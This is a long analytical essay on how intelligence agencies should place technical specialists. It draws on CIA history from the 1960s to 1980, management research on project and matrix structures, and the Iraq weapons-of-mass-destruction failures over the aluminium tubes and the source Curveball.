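The CIA intercepted telemetry itself because the National Security Agency, which managed most American signals interception, did not meet its needs. The CIA had a ground station in Iran and paid for Norwegian collection. In November 1963 Wheelon set up the Foreign Missile and Space Analysis Center under Carl Duckett, a missile expert from the Army, to work out the trajectory, range, accuracy and number of warheads of foreign missiles. According to Richelson, Air Force leaders objected because one of their units had done such work for years, but failed to stop it.

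In a 1994 talk, *And the Truth Shall Keep You Free*, Wheelon argued that OSI benefited immediately from its closeness to technical collection. Weber's account partly supports him. OSI's analysts advised the people who designed and operated the sensors, and information from machines came to outweigh information from people. But Weber also attributes this shift to a shortage of analysts, who had to look for the most productive sources.

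One of Wheelon's best examples suggests that analysts and engineers did not need the same boss. Photo interpreters had trouble finding some sites on film from CORONA, the first American photographic satellite. Wheelon's people took very sharp pictures from a spy plane, blurred them by different amounts, and counted how often interpreters got the right answer at each level. The interpreters needed a good deal more detail than CORONA supplied. A panel under the Stanford physicist Sidney Drell found that no improvement to CORONA would be enough, so the CIA started work on a new satellite. The interpreters worked in Cline's directorate, not Wheelon's, but Wheelon regarded them as his customers, and the experiment succeeded because he measured what they needed.

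OSI's ties with TRW and the nuclear laboratories also came before the move. While he still worked for Cline, Wheelon arranged for Livermore to evaluate Soviet and Chinese nuclear weapons, and he set up a similar project at Sandia. He modelled both on the TRW group, so that outside experts would work continuously with the CIA instead of giving occasional interviews.

### What the move cost OSI

Weber describes years of effort, sometimes with the deputy director's personal help, to build good working relations between OSI and the other analysis offices. After OSI moved to a different directorate in August 1963, it had to maintain those relations even though the heads of the two directorates openly disliked each other. Many in OSI worried about this and were still debating the merits of the move five years later. The separation left OSI's work vulnerable because the CIA's specialists on Soviet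 factories and Soviet leaders had not moved with the office.

The new directorate also broke up OSI, which it had been keen to acquire, by taking positions from it to staff new offices for research, satellites and missile analysis. In October 1965 another group moved from OSI to the missile centre. In Weber's judgement, this took away much of the technical intelligence that mattered most to the nation's leaders. OSI's analysts then had to coordinate their work on missiles and space with a second office in their own directorate, as well as with the economists and political analysts in another directorate.

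OSI adapted by dropping subjects that had few readers and replacing departing staff with good young graduates. It also started a digest of the most important technical news, which came out five days a week from the summer of 1964. Weber, who later became OSI's director, thought its publications were probably more timely and more useful to policy-makers in 1968 than ever before. The smaller office may therefore have been better, though little of the improvement came from the move itself.

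The move also raised the objection that analysts might come to defend their own directorate's machines. OSI had studied the U-2's vulnerability to Soviet defences since 1956, and it continued these studies for the office that flew the plane after both offices came under the same chief. An analyst who concluded that a plane was unsafe, or that a new sensor could not provide the information that justified its cost, would be criticising a project that his chief was fighting for. Weber's account of these studies mentions no pressure on the analysts. The National Reconnaissance Office, which oversaw American spy satellites, trusted them enough in 1967 and 1968 to ask for a study of several of its systems. That is some evidence of their independence, but Weber wrote his history for the same directorate.

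The analysts may have suffered more from neglect than from pressure. Wheelon said that his main task was to transform satellite reconnaissance, and he admitted that this left him too little time for the CIA's computers, which he also managed. The loss of posts suggests that he also gave OSI a lower priority than the satellites.

### Scientists among the spies

The CIA also had scientists among the officers who recruited and ran agents. The CIA's *History of the FI Scientific Intelligence Group* (1965) covers a small group on the Foreign Intelligence Staff of the clandestine service. The history is clearly sympathetic to the group but concedes that it had little influence.

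Until 1959 the group ran some operations of its own. In February 1959 the CIA's Inspector General reported that the area divisions, which ran spies in each region, saw the group as a "malevolent staff competitor". He also thought its relations with OSI were among the worst in the agency. Bissell, who had just taken over the clandestine service, made the group an advisory body. Its new chief pointed out that she had no scientific training, and her superior replied that he preferred someone who understood operations.

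The group then tried to persuade the divisions to collect more scientific intelligence. The Soviet division argued that "an operation was an operation", whatever its subject, and that the best way to obtain scientific secrets was to recruit more Soviet officials. Bissell wanted OSI and the clandestine service to exchange staff, but neither would spare its specialists, and by the end of 1961 the idea had been dropped. OSI wrote guides to help case officers pursue its most important subjects, but these also produced little. In August 1960 Scoville, who then ran OSI, warned that the prospects for collecting scientific intelligence through agents were "very dim" unless the clandestine service tried something new.

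Bissell suspected that he was right, and complained that the service neglected scientific targets while producing many political reports that he called "low grade ore". In January 1961 the group drew up a programme listing what each division should collect and how many full-time scientific case officers it should assign. Bissell approved it with minor reservations, but the history calls the programme's impact "at best, unimpressive". The divisions controlled their own staff and plans, and suspected that the group wanted to take both. The Soviet division could also point to the extraordinary success of Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer then passing secrets to the West, whose case owed nothing to any scientific programme.

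In September 1962 Helms restored the group's authority to run operations and allowed it to hire more people. The head of the Soviet division protested that the group would compete with his own officers. Over about eighteen months the group reviewed some 600 applicants' files but hired only a handful, and at the end of 1963 it was still short of even its reduced authorised strength. It got on better with the Soviet division's own scientific branch, set up in late 1963 or soon after, but the division openly challenged the group's authority again in early 1965.

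The group shared a directorate with the collectors, as OSI did after 1963. But Wheelon could order both his analysts and his engineers to work on a problem, while the group could only advise people whose careers depended on their division chiefs. The scientific branch inside the Soviet division was closer to true embedding because its members answered to the chief who made the plans.

Regular meetings sometimes achieved as much as transferring staff. From 1965, OSI's managers met with managers from the clandestine service's Far East Division to choose important technical subjects and the operations most likely to produce information on them. Weber thought the arrangement highly beneficial. An earlier, similar attempt with the Soviet division had faded after two or three meetings, so the method depended on both sides wanting it.

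### The SS-9

In 1969 the missile centre's findings put the CIA at odds with Melvin Laird, the Secretary of Defense. In March President Nixon dropped the previous administration's plan to defend cities against missiles in favour of Safeguard, a system to protect America's own missiles from a first strike. Laird justified Safeguard by pointing to the SS-9, a very large Soviet missile. He argued that the Soviet Union was seeking the ability to strike first and was putting three independently aimed warheads on each SS-9, which would let a force of 500 destroy a very high proportion of the American missiles.

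The argument depended on each missile's three warheads being aimed independently. If they were, 500 missiles could hit 1,500 places, and the United States had just over 1,000 long-range missiles in silos. If the three warheads fell in a cluster around one aiming point, 500 missiles threatened only roughly 500 silos. Accuracy and explosive power also mattered, because a warhead must be powerful and land close to destroy a hardened silo.

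In tests that began in 1968, the SS-9 released three warheads. Defense Department officials pointed to the spacing of the impact points, which resembled the layout of American missile silos. But this was indirect evidence that the warheads could be aimed separately. To aim them separately, a missile must give each one its own speed or direction, so analysts also wanted to know how the SS-9 released them. The missile centre was responsible for judging whether the warheads were independent and how accurate and powerful they were, and its work went into the CIA's written answers to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in May 1969.

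Throughout the debate, the CIA maintained, against the Defense Department, that the Soviet Union would not deploy the SS-9 with independently aimed warheads. Richelson records that the CIA was right. The Senate nevertheless approved Safeguard by 51 votes to 50, with Vice-President Spiro Agnew casting the deciding vote. The CIA's judgment may have had more effect later. Melvin Goodman, a former CIA analyst, argues in *Science at the CIA* (Issues in Science and Technology) that it cleared the way for the 1972 agreement limiting American and Soviet missiles, though many other things contributed.

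The dispute over that autumn's national estimate of Soviet strategic forces was about a different judgement. The draft said it was highly unlikely that the Soviet Union would try to gain a first-strike capability in the years the estimate covered. Helms, by then the CIA's Director, deleted the passage after an assistant to Laird told him that it contradicted the Secretary's public position. The State Department's intelligence bureau restored it as a footnote. A Senate committee chaired by Frank Church made the episode public in 1976.

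The passage that Helms removed was about intentions, which were the generalists' responsibility. The CIA kept its technical position on the warheads, probably in part because the specialists had telemetry and radar tracks, and a critic had to explain the same recordings in another way. Nobody could prove or refute a judgement about what Soviet leaders would attempt, so it was easier to give up. The missile centre also had the advantage of working outside the department that wanted Safeguard, unlike Wheelon's old group under the Air Force. It had this independence because it was part of the CIA, and would presumably have had it in Cline's old directorate too. The independence did not extend to the estimate as a whole, because the Director had the last word on the text.

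### Back to the analysts

In September 1973 the CIA merged the missile centre with OSI's Defensive Systems Division to form the Office of Weapons Intelligence. This brought specialists on Soviet missiles together with specialists on the defences against American missiles. OSI lost another large subject but kept nuclear intelligence and the general study of foreign science.

On 22 November 1976 the CIA returned both offices to the Directorate of Intelligence, with the stated aim of putting all production of finished intelligence (reports written for policy-makers) in one directorate. According to the CIA booklet, the service that monitored foreign broadcasts and the centre that interpreted photographs moved in the opposite direction at the same time, though Richelson dates the photographic centre's move to 1973. The agency now divided its work by function, with one directorate gathering and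 processing information by technical means and the other interpreting it.

This was close to what Cline had wanted in 1962, but the people in charge had changed. That June, Stevens, the analyst whom Wheelon had reassigned from work on windmills, had become head of the analysis directorate. Leslie Dirks, another of Wheelon's young physicists from OSI, had become head of science and technology. Wheelon had fought the old arrangement because he thought his superior did not understand scientific work. That objection no longer applied in 1976, though the new structure did not require the next head of analysis to have a technical background.

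The engineers may also have needed less help by then, since close contact with analysts probably matters most when engineers are choosing what to build. In 1963 satellites still returned their film in capsules, and the CIA was only beginning to design their successors. By late 1976 the first satellite that could send pictures to the ground almost immediately was ready for launch, and Dirks himself had led its design.

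On 25 February 1980 the CIA merged OSI, then 31 years old, with the weapons office to form the Office of Scientific and Weapons Research. The merger reunited most of the specialists whom the science directorate had divided since 1963. Much as in Scoville's day, they had their own office under the same deputy director as the political and economic analysts.

Goodman thinks the science directorate's loss of offices and people was part of a decline that damaged American intelligence. He also accuses William Casey, Director in the 1980s, and his deputy Robert Gates of exaggerating the range of the Soviet Backfire bomber and the accuracy of the SS-19 missile. Goodman thinks CIA analysts had earlier been right about both. He is a long-standing critic of Gates, and others dispute his account of those years. Even if Goodman is right, a separate science directorate would probably not have protected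 the analysts, because Casey and Gates outranked the heads of every directorate.

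## Research on where specialists should sit, 1965 to 2010

Companies that design aircraft and electronics also have to decide whether to group their engineers by specialty or mix them. These companies are easier to study than intelligence agencies because they run many projects at once, each with a specification, a budget and a deadline. In the spring of 1962, soon after the CIA created its first research directorate, the business school of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) began to study them with NASA funding.

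In this research, a functional department is a group of engineers who share a specialty. In a project team, engineers from several specialties leave their departments and work for one project manager. In a matrix, engineers stay in their departments but also answer to a project manager. The department corresponds roughly to a separate unit of intelligence specialists, and the project team to the embedded model. The matrix resembles the CIA's task forces of 1954, whose members had two chiefs.

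### Three surveys

In *Annual Report Research Program on the Management of Science and Technology 1964-1965*, Marquis (1965) described the MIT programme's study of project organisation. His group chose contracts worth more than $1 million that industrial laboratories had carried out for government agencies, and by July 1965 it had nearly complete data on 37 of a planned 50. All the firms were in aerospace and electronics. The researchers compared each project's cost, timing and technical results with the contract, and asked managers in the company and the agency how well the project had gone. The managers judged success mainly by technical performance and gave the least weight to cost.

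Marquis and his assistant David Straight published the first results in *Organizational factors in project performance* (1965). They found no relation between technical success and whether engineers reported to a project manager or to department heads. But projects with administrative staff on the team had fewer cost and schedule overruns.

Later writers credited this research with a stronger conclusion. *A Summary of Major Research Findings Regarding the Human Element in Project Management* (Baker and Wilemon, 1977) describes a sample of about 100 projects, mostly worth less than $1 million, in which functional departments got better technical results. The projects that performed best overall had a small project team and left more than half of the technical staff in their departments. The smaller contracts suggest that this was a later sample. *The Suitability of Matrix Management for Development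 Projects* gives another account, in which project teams scored only slightly lower than departments on technical success. Any technical advantage for departments is probably small.

The MIT group also studied 22 competitions for Air Force and NASA contracts, in which several firms wrote proposals for the same job. The technical quality of a proposal depended mostly on how many engineers and scientists the laboratory employed and how many of them worked on the proposal. Firms with weak staff apparently could not make up for it by using outside sources of information. OSI had a similar experience with its Boston panel.

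Katz and Allen (1981) studied which manager should have more influence when an engineer has two. Their working paper, *Project Performance and the Locus of Influence in the R&D Matrix*, became a journal article in 1985. They collected questionnaires from more than 2,000 people on 201 projects in ten organisations, and analysed the 104 projects in which at least a quarter of the members reported to separate project and functional managers. Engineers rated which manager had more influence over their work, their pay and promotion, their selection for the project, and the organisation as a whole. More senior managers rated each project's success on a five-point scale, relative to their own expectations.

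Projects did best when the project manager and the department head had equal influence inside the project and the project manager had more influence in the wider organisation. They did worst when the two had equal influence in the wider organisation. In nearly 80 per cent of the projects, engineers thought that their department heads controlled pay and promotion, and those projects had the lowest performance ratings when projects were compared by who held that control. Katz and Allen stressed that engineers respond to the control they can see. If the department head announces a raise alone, engineers assume that the project manager had no say in it.

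This result suggests that, in arrangements like the task forces of 1954, a specialist's temporary chief should have a visible say in the specialist's promotion.

A successful project may also make its manager influential, which would reverse cause and effect. Katz and Allen looked separately at project managers who had been in the job for less than two years, too little time to gain much of a reputation from the project. Projects with influential new managers still averaged 3.56, compared with 3.07 where the two managers had equal influence in the organisation. Companies may still have given their best projects to people who were already powerful. In the government projects, ratings were higher where the project manager controlled pay, so equal influence over pay may not suit a government agency.

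The largest of these surveys is the least favourable to departments. In *Significance of project management structure on development success*, Larson and Gobeli (1989) compared 546 development projects under five structures: the functional department, the project team, and three kinds of matrix, in which the department head had more authority, the project manager had more, or the two had about equal authority. Projects run by departments, or by a matrix in which the department head had more authority, were less successful than the others, even after the researchers allowed for other influences. Projects in a matrix where the project manager had more authority met schedules better than those in an evenly balanced one.

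The projects ranged from pharmaceuticals to household goods, and success was measured by schedule, cost and technical performance, according to *Manajemen Proyek SI Pertemuan 12* (2020), a set of teaching slides from Universitas Esa Unggul. A strong project manager would be expected to help with two of those three measures. A survey also cannot show that the structure caused the success, since companies may give the projects that matter most to them their own teams.

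Other researchers found no best structure. Baker and Wilemon summarise a study of more than 650 projects in which no type of structure was associated with success, though projects whose managers had too little authority tended to fail. Lechler and Dvir (2010), in *An alternative taxonomy of project management structures*, wrote that empirical studies had not provided significant evidence of any relationship between structure and success. That is too strong, given Larson and Gobeli's result, but Lechler and Dvir's explanation is plausible. They argued that researchers had sorted projects into types defined in advance, which may hide differences in how people work.

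A team's effect may also depend on the organisation around it. Floortje Blindenbach-Driessen's 2015 study of 142 projects in 95 firms, summarised in GlobalSpec's *The Engineering Firm's Dilemma*, found that mixed teams helped firms that otherwise grouped people by specialty. They did not help where departments failed to acknowledge one another's expertise. If the same holds for intelligence agencies, mixing analysts would do little under a chief who thinks them interchangeable, as Wheelon believed Cline did.

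### Allen's rule

Thomas Allen, Katz's co-author, had worked on the MIT programme since the 1960s. In *Organizational Structure, Information Technology and R&D Productivity* (1986), he offered a reason why neither structure would always be better. He started from evidence that engineers keep up with their specialty mainly by talking to colleagues who share it, and far less by reading. Departments make this easier, while project teams make it easier to coordinate work across specialties. Allen used three variables to decide which advantage mattered more.

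- **Rate of change of knowledge (dK/dt):** how fast the engineer's specialty is developing. K stands for the knowledge in the field and t for time.
- **Length of assignment (T<sub>i</sub>):** how long a particular engineer will work on the project, which may be much less than the life of the project.
- **Interdependence (I<sub>ss</sub>):** how much the work on one part of the project depends on progress in another, and how complicated the connections between the parts are.

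Allen plotted the rate of change in an engineer's field against the length of the assignment and drew a diagonal line across the graph. Engineers with long assignments in fast-moving fields fall above the line and should stay in their departments, with a matrix link to the project. Those with short assignments or stable fields fall below it and should join the team. The rate of change multiplied by the length of the assignment is roughly how much an engineer will miss while away from the department. Greater interdependence moves the line up, so more engineers belong in the team.

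Because the rule applies to each engineer, one project can use both arrangements. Allen observed that companies usually did the opposite of what he recommended. They left engineers in their departments for projects of six months or a year, and formed teams for projects lasting several years, when engineers had the most to lose by leaving their departments. He expected computers to make coordination easier without replacing conversation between specialists, and this would strengthen the case for departments. *Organizing for Product Development* (2001) uses four variables, and lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare identify the added one as the rate at which the market changes. Teams respond faster to market changes. The equivalent for an intelligence service would be how often its readers change their questions.

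A yearly estimate of a rival's missiles may take only a few months to write, but an analyst who moved permanently to the drafters' office would be away from other missile specialists for years. In the 1960s the field was changing quickly as engineers improved telemetry and put several warheads on one missile. For most of the year, an engineer calculating a missile's range does not need to know how many missiles the factories can build. By Allen's rule, then, most of the specialists belong in a technical unit. An expert in a stable subject, such as the basic physics of ballistic flight, could sit with the drafters without losing much.

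The parts of an estimate depend on one another much more once the drafters start to combine them. Whether a missile carries enough accurate warheads to threaten silos affects what the drafters should write about strategy, and the strategists' questions affect which calculations the engineers do next. The specialists could join the drafters for those weeks and then return to their own unit, since the assignment would be too short for them to lose touch with their field.

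In a one-week crisis, the rule favours a single team even for people in the fastest-moving fields. Suppose aerial photographs show missiles near a border, and the President wants to know whether they can be fired. The answer depends on what photo interpreters see of the fuel trucks, what interceptors hear on the radio, what engineers know about preparation times and whether nuclear specialists think the warheads have arrived. Each may need to revise a judgement when another reports something new, and nobody's knowledge goes out of date in a week. But the team needs people whose knowledge is current when the crisis begins, and a service that has spread its specialists across teams for years may have none.

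Allen's argument has some support in research on how engineers communicate. Katz (1980), in *The Influence of Group Longevity on Project Communication and Project Performance*, studied 50 project groups and found that the longer their members worked together, the more cut off they became from important sources of information. But Allen's 1986 paper did not compare projects that followed the rule with projects that did not, and it did not quantify the dividing line. The rule concerns how specialists should work with others on a shared task, so it gives little guidance on which directorate a whole office should belong to, the question the CIA settled in 1976.

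### What reaches the top

Economists and political scientists have also studied how structure affects the information that reaches the people in charge. McKee (2008), in *The Organizational Design of Intelligence Failures*, argued that no hierarchy for analysis can be truly neutral, and that the evaluation of evidence cannot be separated from the decision that depends on it. The political scientist Thomas Hammond had already argued similarly that the way any government agency groups its staff determines which pieces of information they compare first, so two agencies with the same information but staff grouped differently can give their heads different advice.

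A worked example illustrates R. V. Jones's complaint about sorting information by source. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that a rival has a new radar, and three clues appear: a photograph, an intercepted message and an agent's sketch. Each clue is four times as likely to appear if the radar exists as if it does not. A section that sees only one clue should raise its estimate to about 31 per cent. If sections report only what they think more likely than not, none of the three will report the radar. An analyst who sees all three clues should put the chance at about 88 per cent if the clues are independent, but only 31 per cent if they all came from the same agent.

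McKee concluded that intelligence judgements come mainly from the top down. The 1969 dispute over the SS-9 missile only partly supports this, because the CIA's Director gave way on Soviet intentions but the agency kept its judgement on the warheads.

### Shared error

Garicano and Posner (2005), in *Intelligence Failures*, applied organisational economics to two American failures, the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken belief that Iraq still had weapons of mass destruction. The two cases suggest different reforms, because agencies that share more information are more likely to connect scattered clues but also more likely to repeat one another's mistakes. A second opinion is less useful the more often it is wrong at the same time as the first.

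Suppose that two reviewers check the same estimate, and each is wrong 20 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong 0.2 × 0.2 of the time, or 4 per cent. If they tend to make the same mistakes, the chance is higher. For reviewers who are each wrong with probability p, and whose errors have a correlation of r, the chance that both are wrong is:

p² + r × p × (1 − p)

With p at 0.2 and r at 0.5, this comes to 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16, or 12 per cent. Each reviewer is as accurate as before, but both now miss the same error three times as often.

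Reviewers whose errors are correlated also give the reader fewer warnings that something needs another look. Independent reviewers disagree 32 per cent of the time, but at a correlation of 0.5 they disagree only 16 per cent of the time. When reviewers agree on a yes-or-no question, the chance that they are wrong rises from about 6 per cent if they are independent to about 14 per cent at that correlation. A less accurate reviewer can therefore be more useful. Someone who is wrong 30 per cent of the time, but independently of the first reviewer, cuts the chance that both are wrong to 6 per cent.

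A separate unit is a good check on other analysts only if it makes different mistakes, and putting it in a different office does not ensure that. Before the Soviet nuclear test of 1949, British and American forecasters worked for different governments but made the same mistake about uranium ore. Separate evidence helps most, because a unit with its own sources or its own way of testing a claim can notice when other analysts share a wrong assumption.

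Incentives matter because they may lead analysts with different evidence to the same conclusion. Wheelon's group at TRW, for example, had depended on the Air Force to circulate its findings. In *Why organizations fail*, Garicano and Rayo (2015) trace failures to people who lack the necessary information and people who do not want to act in the organisation's interest. A summary of their work by the Society for Institutional and Organizational Economics (SIOE) adds that staff may keep important information off paper so that their superiors can later deny having known it. A unit that answers to those superiors would be under the same pressure.

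The Army's and Navy's lower forecasts during the missile gap suggest that different incentives can help even when agencies have the same evidence. But if the shared evidence had misled everyone, as it did in 1949, different incentives would probably not have been enough.

Shared error is also a reason to be careful with Allen's rule. The conversations that keep specialists up to date also spread their assumptions, and Katz's finding suggests that long-established groups hear less from outsiders who might object. Allen did not account for this risk, which matters less to a company because failed prototype tests expose errors that all the designers share.

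### Scoring an estimate

Estimates seldom get so clear a test. Some concern weapons that a rival never shows or wars that never start, and a government may change the outcome by acting on the warning. Research on product development therefore applies only in part. Its findings on coordination probably apply, since analysts from several specialties who write one paper have much the same difficulty as engineers who design one machine. Larson and Gobeli's ranking of structures is a weaker guide, because a project manager's skill at meeting deadlines does not make an estimate more accurate. A chapter on organising analysis from the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, similarly describes social science as a source of useful generalisations about trade-offs but not of ready-made instructions for improving intelligence.

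Using Katz and Allen's measure, ratings by senior managers, to judge intelligence estimates would be particularly risky. Managers rating the December 1957 missile estimate at the time would have shared its main assumptions and might have praised it for being clear and on time.

The MIT group had a better design for comparing structures. Allen and his assistants found 16 cases in which the government had paid several companies to solve the same problem, so they could compare the results directly. An intelligence service could ask a separate unit and a mixed team to write the same estimate, keep both drafts, and score them once the facts were known. Marquis found no relation between structure and technical success in 37 finished projects. A service that learned the truth about one or two estimates a year would take decades to collect that many cases.

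## Iraq's weapons, 2001 to 2005: a separate unit that was wrong and specialists who were not heard

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies agreed a National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq. They judged that Iraq had biological weapons and had restarted production of chemical ones, and most thought it was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The United States and Britain invaded in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, which then searched for the weapons, found that Iraq had made no attempt to revive its nuclear programme after 1991. It found no stocks of biological weapons and no substantial stocks of chemical ones.

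The agencies had many specialists. The CIA's specialists worked in the Weapons Intelligence, Non-Proliferation, and Arms Control Center (WINPAC), a separate technical unit formed in 2001 and descended from the Office of Scientific and Weapons Research. The Army and the Energy Department also had technical units. These units disagreed about the most important piece of nuclear evidence, and the one that knew most about centrifuges lost the argument.

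### The aluminium tubes

In March 2001 American intelligence learned that Iraq was trying to buy tubes of 7075-T6, a high-strength aluminium alloy under international export controls. The tubes were 81 millimetres across and about 900 millimetres long, with walls a little over 3 millimetres thick. A seizure in Jordan that June gave the agencies samples. By November Iraqi buyers wanted 100,000 tubes.

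The tubes could serve as rotors in gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas. The heavier atoms collect near the rotor wall, and the lighter ones that a bomb needs stay nearer the middle. The tubes could also serve as motor casings for small artillery rockets. Iraq already had such a rocket, the Nasser 81, which its engineers had copied from the Italian Medusa. In 1996 Iraq had told international inspectors about a stock of more than 50,000 tubes for the Nasser, of the same alloy and dimensions.

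According to The New York Times, a junior CIA analyst first championed the centrifuge explanation in April 2001. The fullest account of what followed is the *Case Study* of the WMD Commission, which President George W. Bush appointed in 2004 under Laurence Silberman, a federal judge, and Charles Robb, a former senator. WINPAC's analysts thought the alloy, manufacturing tolerances and price all exceeded what a rocket required. The walls were thick for a centrifuge, but before 1991 Iraq had worked on an old design by the American physicist Jesse Beams, with aluminium rotors more than 3 millimetres thick. WINPAC argued that Iraq would build what it could, and that old aluminium designs were the only ones it had managed without much foreign help.

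The Energy Department's centrifuge specialists agreed that someone could make a centrifuge from the tubes, but calculated that it would be a very poor one. A prototype that Iraq had built with German help before 1991 had four to five times the capacity. With the tubes, Iraq would need 10,000 to 14,000 machines to enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year. It was trying to buy enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000 machines, and no country that had secretly sought a bomb had ever run so many. The Beams design had never worked beyond a pilot plant.

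The specialists also answered the arguments about the tubes' tolerances and price. Engineers who copy someone else's equipment often specify finer tolerances than they need. Iraq would also have had to machine the tubes heavily to turn them into rotors, which would have wasted the precision it was paying for. The tubes cost up to $17.50 each, which the estimate treated as a sign of high priority. An American manufacturer quoted the Energy Department $19.27 for similar tubes without the tight tolerances.

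R. V. Jones had warned against letting a country's own designers judge a rival's work, but following his warning in this case would have led to the wrong conclusion. The Energy Department's experts assumed, as he would have predicted, that Iraq would choose a modern design like the ones they respected. WINPAC replied, much as he might have, that Iraq would build what it knew how to build. But the Energy Department had also looked at the rocket, and in August 2001 it published a detailed assessment of the Nasser's tubes, with their dimensions. A year later, when a CIA officer suggested obtaining the specifications of the Medusa, the CIA refused on the grounds that it had already judged the tubes to be for centrifuges.

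WINPAC had no rocket specialists of equal standing, so it relied on the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the government's experts on conventional weapons. The Center's analysts said the tubes were poor material for rockets and had walls that were too thick, and in September 2002 they called the tubes' use in rockets "highly unlikely". But rocket makers in Russia, Switzerland and twelve other countries used the same alloy. The analysts did not know the dimensions of Iraq's Nasser 81 rocket, and later said they had not received the Energy Department's paper.

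The Center's opinion made WINPAC more confident because it seemed to be a second, independent judgement from people with different training. But both groups had made the same omission, so their agreement was weak evidence. The WMD Commission called the Center's mistake on rockets the most serious failure because the facts were available. It considered the centrifuge question more evenly balanced.

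The rocket explanation left it unclear why Iraq was still trying to buy precise tubes abroad when, just before the war, it accepted poorer, home-made ones for the same rockets. The Iraq Survey Group attributed this to bureaucracy and fear. The head of Iraq's military industries made unreasonable demands, and his engineers had tightened the specifications partly to appear to be fixing the rockets' inaccuracy. An analyst in 2002 could not have known this, but could still have seen that the tubes matched a rocket Iraq already made.

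### From better evidence to a dissent

The CIA told senior officials that agencies disagreed about the tubes, but that all agreed the tubes *could* be used in centrifuges. This was true, but it led many readers and analysts to conclude that Iraq intended to use them that way. *Iraq's Hunt for Aluminum Tubes*, a CIA paper, called Iraq's purchases "compelling evidence" of a renewed enrichment programme. It mentioned that "some" in the intelligence agencies preferred the rocket explanation, then cited the Army's experts against them. Readers could not tell that the doubters included the government's main centrifuge experts.

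The nuclear specialists' Joint Atomic Energy Intelligence Committee might have dealt with the dispute over the tubes before it reached the October estimate. The committee had written the agencies' common assessments of Iraq's nuclear work in 1994, 1997 and 1999, but the WMD Commission mentions no committee paper on the tubes. The two sides circulated rival papers, then met to coordinate the estimate under heavy time pressure.

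At that meeting the National Security Agency and the agency that interprets satellite images, neither of which had any special knowledge of centrifuges, sided with the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency. The Energy Department, which had centrifuge laboratories, and the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented. The estimate therefore reported the view of "most agencies", which gave the satellite-image agency the same weight as the Energy Department. The Institute for Science and International Security (2003), an American research group that studies nuclear programmes, complained that this way of reaching agreement had let weak evidence prevail over strong.

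The Energy Department, which had the best technical unit on centrifuges, also weakened its own dissent. It rejected the tubes as evidence but joined the majority on the question the President cared about, agreeing that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. It cited attempts to buy magnets and balancing machines, the reassembly of Iraqi nuclear scientists, and reports that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa. The uranium reports depended on forged documents. A senior official responsible for the estimate said he had never fully understood the department's logic. The department's analyst at the meeting denied any political pressure but told the WMD Commission that the department "didn't want to come out before the war and say [Iraq] wasn't reconstituting".

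The State Department's bureau made the best judgement on the nuclear programme. Its dissent, reproduced in Leading to War's *How did the U.S. government lead its people to war?*, accepted the Energy Department's view that the tubes were poorly suited to centrifuges. The bureau then weighed the remaining evidence itself and found, at most, a limited effort. It was a general intelligence office with no centrifuge laboratory, and it did well because it knew which specialists to believe on the tubes and did not defer to them on everything else.

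Further tests did not settle the dispute over the tubes. A CIA contractor had spun a tube at 60,000 revolutions a minute before the estimate. In January 2003 more tests suggested that the tubes were too weak for a centrifuge. The CIA objected that the test equipment might have failed rather than the tubes, and the contractors sent corrected results in which the tubes survived 90,000 revolutions a minute. The Energy Department did not accept them. One former senior official compared the tests to "throwing a lighted match into gasoline". The CIA had both hired the testers and judged their method, so the Energy Department had little reason to trust the result.

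### Curveball and the working design

The CIA's biological weapons specialists prevailed, unlike the specialists who had been right about the tubes, but their assessment was wrong. The estimate's claim that Iraq made germ weapons in mobile laboratories rested almost entirely on one Iraqi chemical engineer, codenamed Curveball. A foreign intelligence service questioned him and would not let the Americans do so. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the Defense Department's human intelligence service circulated almost 100 of his reports. Its officers considered themselves a "conduit" and left it to the analysts to decide whether he was reliable.

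WINPAC's analysts checked the parts of Curveball's account that they knew how to check. His descriptions were detailed and technically accurate, and some of the buildings he mentioned existed. American contractors later built to his design and found that it worked. In the estimate, the agencies called him "credible", apparently meaning that his account was technically plausible. Readers who did not know this would have taken it to mean that he was trustworthy.

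A workable design is weak evidence that anyone built the machine, because an engineer who is lying can also describe one that works. If, for example, a truthful witness would give a workable design nine times in ten and a lying engineer six times in ten, success in the contractors' test should raise an initial 50 per cent chance that Curveball was truthful only to 60 per cent. A test that he would have failed if he were lying, such as finding the laboratories where he placed them, would have given much stronger evidence. Analysts had one such test, in satellite pictures that showed a wall across the path he said the trailers used. They set this aside and suggested that the Iraqis had put up a temporary wall as a deception.

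The CIA officers who dealt with the foreign service had their own doubts about Curveball. One of their chiefs reported that a representative of the service had called him crazy and possibly a fabricator. On 19 December 2002 an officer from the same division argued with a WINPAC biological weapons analyst over whether to rely on him. The officer said that his corroborated details proved only that he had been to the places, and that he might have found some of the rest in published sources. The analyst replied that the officer did not know his reporting well enough to judge it. The official who had called the meeting regarded the analyst as the "master" of the case and sided with her. By the officer's account, when she took her objections to the head of the CIA's secret operations, he told her that such judgements belonged to analysts. He did not recall the meeting but agreed with the principle.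 Secretary of State Colin Powell used Curveball's claims at the United Nations in February 2003, and the CIA withdrew Curveball's reports in May 2004.

This case complicates the argument for bringing analysts closer to collectors. WINPAC's analyst on Iraqi germ weapons had good relations with the operations officers and saw their messages about Curveball's drinking and disappearances, which analysts outside the CIA did not see. WINPAC had the access that the Office of Scientific Intelligence had pressed for in 1949, and so had better information than anyone else, but it did not change its view. Its analysts had the authority to judge Curveball's reliability, but they were trained to assess the equipment he described.

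### The know-how a weapon needs

In *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013), Kathleen Vogel, an American scholar of science and security, argued from the Curveball case that American analysts tend to treat a biological weapon as a matter of equipment, materials and written recipes. She said they neglect the skills that scientists learn by practice and pass on by working together, and the organisation that keeps a team going. On this view, WINPAC asked whether a fermenter could work on a truck, when the harder question was whether Iraqi teams could build and run one under sanctions.

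Something similar happened with VX, a nerve agent. An openDemocracy article on the lack of practical experience among those who assess weapons describes a 1997 meeting of experts from several countries. The Iraqis understood the chemistry of VX and admitted that they had tried to produce it on an industrial scale, so the experts concluded that Iraq must have been able to do so. American and British officials later used this conclusion to support claims about large hidden quantities.

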